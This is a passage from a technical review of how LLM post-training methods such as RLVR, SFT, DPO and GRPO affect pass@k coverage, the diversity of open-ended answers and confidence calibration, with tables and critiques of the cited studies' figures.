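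Another approach helps the policy with problems it can't yet solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 samples per training problem to sort problems by difficulty. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, then trained it with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points with this method but fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR.

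The base models left a reported total of 538 problems unsolved, and 226 of these became solvable after training. The trained models left 350 unsolved, which implies that only 38 problems were solvable before training but not after. But the reported counts don't always match the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, while the reported count is 86.

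Some starting scores also look too low to reflect ability. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge competition mathematics, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt. A length limit or a problem with answer format may have lowered such scores, in which case part of the improvement comes from finishing answers within the limit or formatting them correctly. The method also includes a teacher's solutions, so the results show the combined effect of a little distillation and reinforcement learning.

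### Why the results disagree

Two small replications point in opposite directions. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed Ai2's OLMo-2-1B through reinforcement learning and found that its pass@256 on GSM8K rose. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the guide subtitled *What Broke & Why*, reports that pass@64 fell for Qwen3-14B. The table compares them with larger experiments, all using RLVR without a teacher:

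| Source | Starting model | Test problems | Pass@1 | Pass@k at large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 821 competition problems | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% (k = 256) |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Minerva and OlympiadBench | 26.5% → 37.7% | 79.7% → 70.6% (k = 256) |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 9.2% → 12.4% | 73.6% → 55.4% (k = 256) |
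| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 20.3% → 46.2% | 91.7% → 96.4% (k = 256) |
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B | GSM8K | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% (k = 256) |
| Verma | Qwen3-14B | 30 mathematics problems | up 2.1 points | 66.7% → 63.3% (k = 64) |

Chance could explain both small results. OLMo-2-1B rose from 121 to 124 of 128 problems, and Qwen3-14B fell from 20 to 19 of 30. Bangera and Gupta's first checkpoint came 200 steps into reinforcement learning, so their figures exclude any coverage lost or gained before then. Verma cancelled a longer run because of the result but calls it decisive only for that setup.

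The larger disagreements have other explanations, including the length of training. In experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, coverage kept falling after pass@1 on new problems had nearly stopped rising. Early and late checkpoints from the same run can therefore support different conclusions.

Longer training doesn't have to narrow coverage if the data and method also change. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, the ProRL work argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can keep a trained model ahead at large k. Verma describes ProRL as using a wide range of tasks and periodically resetting the reference model, but did not test it. Repeating a few thousand mathematics problems for 20 epochs is a quite different kind of long training. No experiment here separates the effect of more steps from the effect of more varied data.

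The effect also depends on the starting model. With ordinary RLVR, Cai and colleagues saw a large loss for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a gain for Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark. A starting model that is weak or formats its answers badly can improve more at every k. Earlier SFT can't fully explain narrowing, since Yue and colleagues found narrowing in mathematics when training started directly from base models. Those base models may already have seen similar solutions, though. Wen and colleagues note that Qwen2.5's pretraining data could include benchmark problems, which would let it recall an answer in a few tries.

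How much narrowing a benchmark can reveal depends on its difficulty. Chen and colleagues found the clearest losses on benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, which contain many problems that the base model solves only occasionally. On an easy benchmark such as GSM8K, nearly every problem has a high enough success rate that the model can still solve it after some narrowing. If the benchmark is very hard, 256 samples may be too few for the base model to overtake the trained one.

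### What large-k scores show about ability

If a model's success rate on a problem is 1 in 1,000, it has a 23% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If training raises the success rate to 1 in 100, pass@256 rises to 92%, and the problem will usually move from unsolved to solved. We can't tell from sampling whether the model acquired a new method or made a very rare one more common. Similarly, a problem that moves from solved to unsolved doesn't prove that the model lost an ability, because the success rate may only have fallen too low to detect with 256 samples.

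In principle, a model needn't lose the ability to solve any training problem during RLVR. For small β, the ideal policy is the reference model with its wrong answers removed, which would solve every problem that the reference model had any chance of solving. Losses on training problems therefore come from the updates or from the limits of the network. On new problems, coverage also depends on how the training generalizes.

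Bangera and Gupta inserted arithmetic errors into worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect their effects in the model's internal activations. For one type of error, the classifiers' accuracy stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across 13 checkpoints, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representation of these errors. This supports sharpening in one small model, but the test covers only simple arithmetic, where the model may have had little left to learn.

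Sharpening can also create new abilities in practice when a task has many steps, each of which the base model can already sometimes complete. Suppose a task requires ten successive steps, and the base model completes each with probability 0.3. It finishes the whole task about 6 times in a million, so its pass@256 is about 0.2%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 0.9, the model finishes the task 35% of the time.

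## At which stage of post-training do open-ended answers become alike?

A request for a story or advice can have many good answers, so a model loses something useful when it gives nearly the same one every time. Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training causes this loss of diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) cite earlier work that attributed the loss to DPO in storytelling, the reward stage in creative tasks and SFT in reasoning. They then measured diversity at every stage of one model family and found that, on open-ended prompts, most of the loss occurred during SFT.

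### Four measures of variety

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and calculated four scores:

- **Distinct word sequences.** This score counts the different sequences of one to five tokens and divides by the number expected from random draws, which corrects for length. With U different sequences among T in total, and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is U / (V [1 − (1 − 1/V)ᵀ]), averaged over the five sequence lengths.
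- **Embedding distance.** A network turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers. It is 0 when all answers have the same vector and close to 1 when they are unrelated.
- **Logical contradiction.** A classifier estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. The score is 1 minus the average of P(implies) − P(contradicts), so it exceeds 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.
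- **Effective number of distinct answers.** This score, also called the Vendi score, is the exponential of the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues, after dividing them by the number of answers. Two groups of eight identical answers, with unrelated meanings, score 2. Sixteen answers that all have a similarity of 0.88 to one another score about 1.9.

These measures can disagree because each captures only some kinds of difference. Sixteen rewordings of one opinion contain many distinct word sequences but have a small embedding distance. "The tax will help small shops" and "The tax will hurt small shops" contradict each other, though they share a topic and nearly all their words. The Vendi score uses the same similarities as embedding distance, so agreement between the two isn't independent evidence.

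Embedding distance matches human judgments of diversity better than distinct word sequences do. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports results on a benchmark where crowd workers wrote five different continuations of a text, then paraphrased one of them five times. Across three tasks, the best cut-off on embedding distance separated the two kinds of set with 79% to 90% accuracy, compared with 68% to 77% for distinct word sequences and 50% for guessing.

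### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo 3 models after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that ranged from mathematics and code to summaries, stories and contested questions. The checkpoints are the base model and three lines of descendants:

- **Think** went through SFT on 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO, then a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty.
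- **Instruct** started from the Think model after SFT. It went through a second round of SFT, on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources and without reasoning traces, followed by its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how much embedding distance changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance. The open-ended rows average four tasks: general instructions (Alpaca), stories (WritingPrompts), contested questions (PRISM) and real user requests (WildBench).

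| Line | Tasks | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | All 15 | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Think | Open-ended | −60 | −5 | +3 | 39 |
| Instruct | All 15 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Instruct | Open-ended | −56 | −10 | −2 | 33 |
| RL-Zero | All 15 | none | none | −7 | 93 |
| RL-Zero | Open-ended | none | none | −10 | 90 |

Across all tasks, DPO looks much more harmful in the Instruct line than in the Think line. Most of that difference comes from tasks with narrower goals. DPO removed 53% and 44% of the base model's variety on two sets of news summaries, and 63% on predicting the output of code. It removed 9% on stories and only 2% on real user requests.

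The Instruct line's figure for SFT does not show that variety rose during the second round of SFT. That round began with a model that had lost 62% of the base model's variety and reduced the loss to 38%. Training on broader data therefore restored some variety, with the same kind of loss function that was in use when variety first fell. On the four open-ended tasks, however, the second round restored only about four points, and on real user requests variety fell further.

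Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's early collapse to its two teachers, whose answers probably resemble each other. This is plausible, because SFT teaches a model to match the distribution of its training data. But the two SFT datasets also differ in their reasoning traces, prompts and function-calling examples. We can't tell how much the number of teachers matters without a run that changes only that number.

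The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety partly because they changed so little, so their result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety. Their stories beat the base model's in about half of the comparisons made by an automated judge, while those of the final Think and Instruct models won about 97%. On Alpaca, three of the six RL-Zero models lost around half of the base model's embedding distance, although a later version trained longer on code lost almost none.

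Answers to the story prompts became more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. All models were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. The base model's word-sequence score was higher at a higher temperature, so part of the rise may reflect repetition within its answers. Lowering the temperature reduced the base model's embedding distance by 11% on average, which is small compared with the losses at SFT.

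On the contested questions, the final Think model's contradiction score was 1.04, close to the base model's 1.09, while the Instruct model's was 0.95. The Think model's answers may still take opposing sides even though they are worded similarly. Karouzos and colleagues caution that incoherence could also produce contradictory answers, and that none of their measures can show which viewpoints have disappeared.

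### Does writing out the reasoning cause the loss?

The Think models reason in writing before they answer, which might make their answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip the reasoning. They excluded the reasoning text from every measurement, so the test compares only final answers.

They conclude that the loss of variety lies in the weights, because skipping the reasoning did not restore it. Their scores support this for open-ended prompts, where skipping the reasoning raised the final Think model's embedding distance only from 0.199 to 0.245 on stories and from 0.091 to 0.102 on contested questions. For summaries, though, embedding distance roughly doubled on all three datasets. The extra variety may consist largely of bad summaries, because quality also fell sharply. On one news dataset, the share of summaries that the judge preferred to human-written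 references dropped from 98% to 50%.

### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer?

Like entropy, embedding distance can fall simply because a model makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared embedding distance among all answers with embedding distance among correct answers only, on six tasks that a program can check. They count the part of the fall that persists among correct answers as genuine narrowing:

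| Task | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three benchmarks) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The figure for MBPP looks too low. Between the base model and the final Think model, embedding distance fell by 0.202 among all answers and by 0.132 among correct ones, which is 65% as much. The comparison is also uneven because it includes only prompts with at least two correct answers. A weak base model gets two correct answers mostly on easier prompts, so the two models' averages cover different problems.

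Nobody can make the same split for stories or advice. The judge strongly preferred the trained models' stories, which suggests that training removed many bad ones. But the judge compared two stories at a time, so it couldn't detect whether a model kept writing the same one.

### Other comparisons between stages

OLMo-2-7B, an earlier Allen Institute model, shows a similar pattern. Khoriaty and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt from it after each stage. In their own measure of variety, a second model, Qwen2.5-3B, predicts the tenth answer from the other nine. The score is higher when the tenth is harder to predict, and a coherence factor keeps random text from counting as variety.

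| Stage | General instructions | Prompts chosen to invite variety |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for 76% of the total fall in the score on the first set and 63% on the second, and RLVR for 5% or less on both. But only the models from SFT onward received their prompts in a chat format, so the drop at SFT reflects both the training and the format. The score also falls when individual answers are more predictable, even if they don't resemble one another.

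Some results point to preference training instead. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023) showed that RLHF reduces variety both among answers to one prompt and between answers to different prompts. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, sampled answers all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

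Olmo 3 shows both patterns on that benchmark. In the Instruct line, the model after SFT had lost only 8% of the base model's variety, and DPO removed another 48%. In the Think line, SFT removed 66% and DPO removed 13%. A stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages have left, so a study of one training sequence can't establish that DPO or SFT is always the main cause.

### Do raters prefer typical text?

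Preference training may also narrow answers because of the preferences themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters have a typicality bias: they prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better. They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for being likely under the base model:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log ref(y)

Substituting this into the formula for the tilted distribution gives

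p(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

When two answers are equally good, the bias makes training raise the ratio of their probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, much as lowering the temperature does. Without the bias, the ratio would stay as it was under the reference model. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so an answer that starts out twice as likely as the other ends up 104 times as likely.

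Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using probabilities from GLM 4.5 Base.

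These estimates are better evidence that the tendency exists than of how strong it is. Zhang and colleagues used log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token is equivalent to 0.0057 for the whole answer. The exponent at β = 0.1 is then 1.06, so a ratio of 2 to 1 barely changes. Answers matched on correctness can also differ in quality in other ways. A typical answer may be clearer, and preferring it for that reason isn't a bias.

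Typicality bias can't directly explain a loss of diversity during SFT, which uses no preference comparisons, although SFT data written by other models may carry over the effects of their preference training. Collecting more ratings won't remove the bias where it operates, because, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes, even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences would preserve their taste for conventional answers.

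### What chat templates contribute

Chat models usually receive a prompt inside a template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's message from the assistant's reply. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that the template reduces variety. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without it, on nine tasks. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of short stories, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers had an embedding distance of 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. In another test, they asked a model 1,024 times for a random news item. It wrote mostly about science with the template, but also covered sports, health and politics without it.

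The exact markers matter little. Replacing them with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", still gave less variety than the bare request. Yun and colleagues suggest that during SFT, models learn to associate a conversation's layout with a narrow way of answering. If so, the bare request gives more variety partly because it differs from the conditions the model was trained under.

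Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on templated conversations, then tested it with and without the template. Without the template, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 39% to 24%, and its score for following format instructions fell from 31% to 16%. Some of the extra variety seen without the template may therefore come from answers that ignore the request.

Training without a template avoided most of this drop in scores. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned and tested on plain instructions, scored 44% on the mathematics and 31% on the format instructions. Its embedding distance on WritingPrompts was 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the model that used templates throughout. On two sets of shorter stories the gain in variety was small, and its book recommendations were less varied. The format of SFT data can therefore affect variety even when the content stays the same,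 but the effect depends on the task.

Templates probably explain only part of the drop that Khoriaty and colleagues measured at SFT. One of the five models, Tülu 3 8B after SFT, comes from the same institute as OLMo-2. Its embedding distance on WritingPrompts was 15% lower with the template than without it.

### Do different companies' models give the same answers?

If models from different developers resemble one another, switching between them won't restore the variety each has lost. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this resemblance using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. They tested more than 70 models and analyzed 25 in detail, drawing 50 answers per request from each at a temperature of 1.0.

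In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Those two models used several identical phrases to describe an iPhone case, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. For each request, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers, which came from about eight models on average.

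The figures look less dramatic against a suitable baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original models and compared pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. The lowest averages between models in the original work are therefore about what answers with different ideas would produce. A real effect remains, because the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

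The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two visible groups of answers, one built around rivers and the other around weaving. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, 90% of the original answers mentioned a river and 3% mentioned weaving, so there was one dominant idea and many rare ones. In a new sample from 15 more recent models, 81% mentioned a river.

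People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that do the same may be reproducing a common human choice or exaggerating it. We can't tell which, because neither group of researchers has a reliable sample of human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample, but suspected that language models had written most of it.

These data also don't establish that post-training causes the similarity between models, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare the models with their base versions. They suggest shared training data and text generated by other models as possible causes. The Think line illustrates the second possibility, since its SFT data came from two models by other developers.

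### How much is due to the algorithm, and how much to the data?

The evidence suggests that the effect of SFT on variety depends mainly on the data. With the same loss function, variety fell sharply on one dataset and partly recovered on another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that SFT has no built-in bias towards collapse, and that answers can end up less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced an open model's habit of writing about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

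Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless see a limit to what better data can do, because the Think and Instruct lines ended with similar variety, 38% and 34% of the base model's. They infer that data determines when variety falls and how sharply, while raising the final level requires a different algorithm. This inference is weaker than it looks, because no run changed the algorithm while keeping the data fixed. The Instruct line also started from the Think line's weights and used the same pool of prompts for DPO, which may explain why the two ended with similar variety.

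In preference training, the effects of the two causes multiply. In the formula for typicality bias, α comes from the raters and the developer chooses β. A small β also magnifies errors in a reward model. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality.

Separating the causes would require a factorial experiment that trains copies of one model with DPO and with PPO on the same comparisons, then repeats both runs with comparisons from a broader group of raters. The equivalent experiment for SFT would vary only the number of teachers. Karouzos and colleagues list direct tests of data composition as future work.

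## Do a post-trained model's answer probabilities still match how often it is right?

Training that concentrates probability on fewer answers makes a model more confident, whether or not it becomes more accurate. This matters for questions with a right answer, because software can use the model's probabilities to decide when to look something up or ask a person. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, credit Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) with finding that RLHF often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions. Developers have published little on calibration since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports on nine later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

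### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a bin holds 200 of 1,000 answers, and the model's average confidence in them is 95% but only 70% are right. The gap is 0.25, so this bin adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the ECE.

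The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence pᵢ and outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

If every answer in the bin has a confidence of exactly 95%, each right answer has a squared error of 0.0025 and each wrong one 0.9025. Since 70% of the answers are right, the average is 0.27. With a confidence of 70%, the average would be 0.21. The difference is the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.25².

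A model's confidence can have a low ECE and still be no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 70% and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, though its Brier score is 0.21. To measure only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

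Studies also measure confidence in different ways, such as the probability of the letter A in a multiple-choice test, the average probability of an answer's tokens, or the share of sampled answers that agree. ECEs from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

### Why log loss produces calibration

Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce the average log loss on these questions from 0.696 to 0.673. The model could do this by multiplying the odds of its top answer by 0.64 whenever its confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already make improvements this simple.

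To see when no improvement is left, let c be the confidence in the top answer and a its accuracy. Multiply that answer's probability by exp(τ) and renormalize. At τ = 0, the slope of the average log loss is

c − a

The slope is zero only when confidence equals accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment based on that confidence lowers the log loss. They call the loss condition local loss optimality because it compares the model only with slightly adjusted versions of itself, not with every possible model.

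Maximizing reward, by contrast, favors always giving the answer that is most often right, as in the earlier example with answers A and B. Here it would push confidence from 70% towards 100%. A KL penalty stops the rise sooner, but not at the calibrated value. For example, if there are only two possible answers, the reference model is calibrated at 60% and β is 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds by e² and the optimal policy has a confidence of 92%. This argument does not apply as it stands to a reward that scores the confidence itself.

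DPO minimizes a log loss on labelers' choices between answers. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that it therefore fits the probability that one answer is preferred to another, not the probability that an answer is right. At a small β, even a perfect fit to those preferences produces the preference collapse described earlier.

The argument that base models are calibrated assumes that pretraining makes every easy improvement, which has been only partly proved. It also isn't obvious which improvements are easy. A model writes one token at a time, and "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin differently. To make all of them less likely, the network has to predict before the first token how often its answer will end up meaning Paris, though it doesn't have to know whether Paris is correct. The theory therefore predicts calibration only when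 the model's eventual answer is predictable from the question and the question resembles the training text.

### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. For each question, they gave the model five examples, sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. They measured confidence as the share of samples in the largest group, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was right.

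Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a few words or a full sentence. Size made little difference, even below a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned (post-trained) models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, was released in two versions, one trained with SFT only and one with SFT followed by DPO, so the two stages can be compared. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the SFT version stayed closer to the base model. This matches the theory, since SFT uses log loss on answers and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one model family, and the DPO stage also introduced new data.

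### Reasoning before the answer

Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions were also miscalibrated, even without post-training. They were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest share of the samples. If 60% of the samples reach the right answer on every problem and the rest scatter among different wrong ones, confidence, measured as the most common answer's share, is 60%, but that answer is right every time. A single sample is still right 60% of the time, so the confidence is too low only for the majority answer.

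The theory explains this by the difficulty of predicting the result of a calculation before doing it. To test the explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's own distribution of final answers from the question alone. The add-ons failed in the runs with written reasoning and in one run with the smallest model, and calibration was usually poor in those runs. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones, so the combined effect of reasoning and post-training depends on the task.

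The probability of the final answer token is a poor substitute for the share of samples that give that answer. If 60% of reasoning chains argue for A and 40% for B, the token "A" may still have a probability above 99% once a chain has argued for A. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled 64 answers per question from models before RLVR and measured how often the final choice had a probability above 99%. It concludes that ordinary RLVR can't improve calibration, because RLVR can only reinforce sampled answers, and these already end in overconfident tokens.

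### Base and chat models on MMLU

In multiple-choice tests, the probability a model assigns to each letter, A to D, directly measures its confidence in that answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They ran the tuned models both with and without the chat template.

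| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template | Accuracy, base → tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
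| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% → 74.5% |

Every tuned model was more accurate but less well calibrated than its base model. On average, tuning added 0.131 to the expected calibration error (ECE) and the template added another 0.027, so tuning accounted for about five-sixths of the increase.

The larger model in each family has a lower ECE after tuning, partly because it makes fewer mistakes. A model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. Gemma 3 4B is wrong 42% of the time and has an ECE of 0.42, so it is nearly certain of almost every answer. The ratio of ECE to error rate differs more between families than between model sizes. It is 53% and 54% for the two Llama models, 82% and 89% for Qwen, and 96% or more for Gemma. Developers' training recipes evidently matter a great deal, but this comparison can't show which part is responsible.

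This reading assumes the figures cover only each model's top answer. The paper describes them as covering all four options, but Gemma 3 4B's Brier score of 0.416 is too high for that. With four probabilities that sum to at most one and an accuracy of 58%, the score could not exceed 0.36.

### Longer factual answers and the template

The template mattered more when models had to write the answer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models 22,267 factual questions and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The instruction-tuned model had a higher ECE in every pair, rising from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.042 to 0.400 for Qwen3-8B. Unlike on MMLU, accuracy fell, by 8 to 11 percentage points, and this drop accounts for part of the increase in ECE.

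Huang and colleagues also counted confident errors, wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%:

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Without the template, 51% of the increase in confident errors remained for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and 15% for Llama. These counts don't support the paper's conclusion that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence. The counts are also rough, since another table in the paper gives a different figure, 1,768 confident errors, for the tuned Qwen3-8B with its template. Even so, every tuned model made several times as many confident errors as its base model when both received the same kind of prompt.

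When the researchers sampled ten new answers, at a temperature of 0.7, to the questions the tuned models had confidently answered wrong, the models repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of cases. Checking whether samples agree would therefore miss most of these errors.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

Software can also prompt a model to judge whether an answer is correct and read off the probability of "true". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each MMLU option either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the probability of "true" was 16 percentage points higher when the option appeared as the model's own reply.

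The bias also affected the confidence that models stated in words. When a model gave its confidence as a percentage, it was 18 points higher for the model's own answers. When the model chose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", its confidence was 27 points higher after conversion to numbers. The effect varied widely between models. The stated percentage rose by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 35 for Qwen3 30B.

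Only one of the four options can be right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they appeared as the user's answers, it was between 135% and 243%. In ordinary use, some extra confidence in answers from the assistant's turn would be reasonable, because the model chose them. Here, though, the researchers inserted all four options, three of which were wrong.

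The same bias appeared on open-ended questions and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where the probability of "true" was 8 points higher for the model's own answers. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would instead raise confidence in the user's answers. To reduce the bias without training, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest copying the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by 0.10 on average for the probability of "true" and by 0.26 for the phrases.

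### Can we blame PPO, DPO or GRPO?

Most of these comparisons set a base model against a finished chat model, so they can't assign the change to one algorithm.

Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with three methods on the same data and averaged the results over seven tasks. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label on four tasks. On the other three, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "yes".

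| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The abstract states that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but ECE fell with both, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what GRPO does to a calibrated model. It does show that SFT can repair much of the damage, although SFT had an advantage because the training data covered the same seven tasks and included questions about whether an answer was correct, with the right reply as the target.

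*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* similarly reports that GRPO raised accuracy more than SFT did but left models overconfident. The SFT models were much better calibrated, even on data unlike the training set.

However, SFT does not guarantee good calibration, because log loss calibrates a model to its training data, and users' questions may be quite different. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) argues that fine-tuning makes a network's internal representations less diverse, which can significantly worsen calibration on new data. The paper also found that label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to the others, can reduce calibration error with little loss of accuracy.

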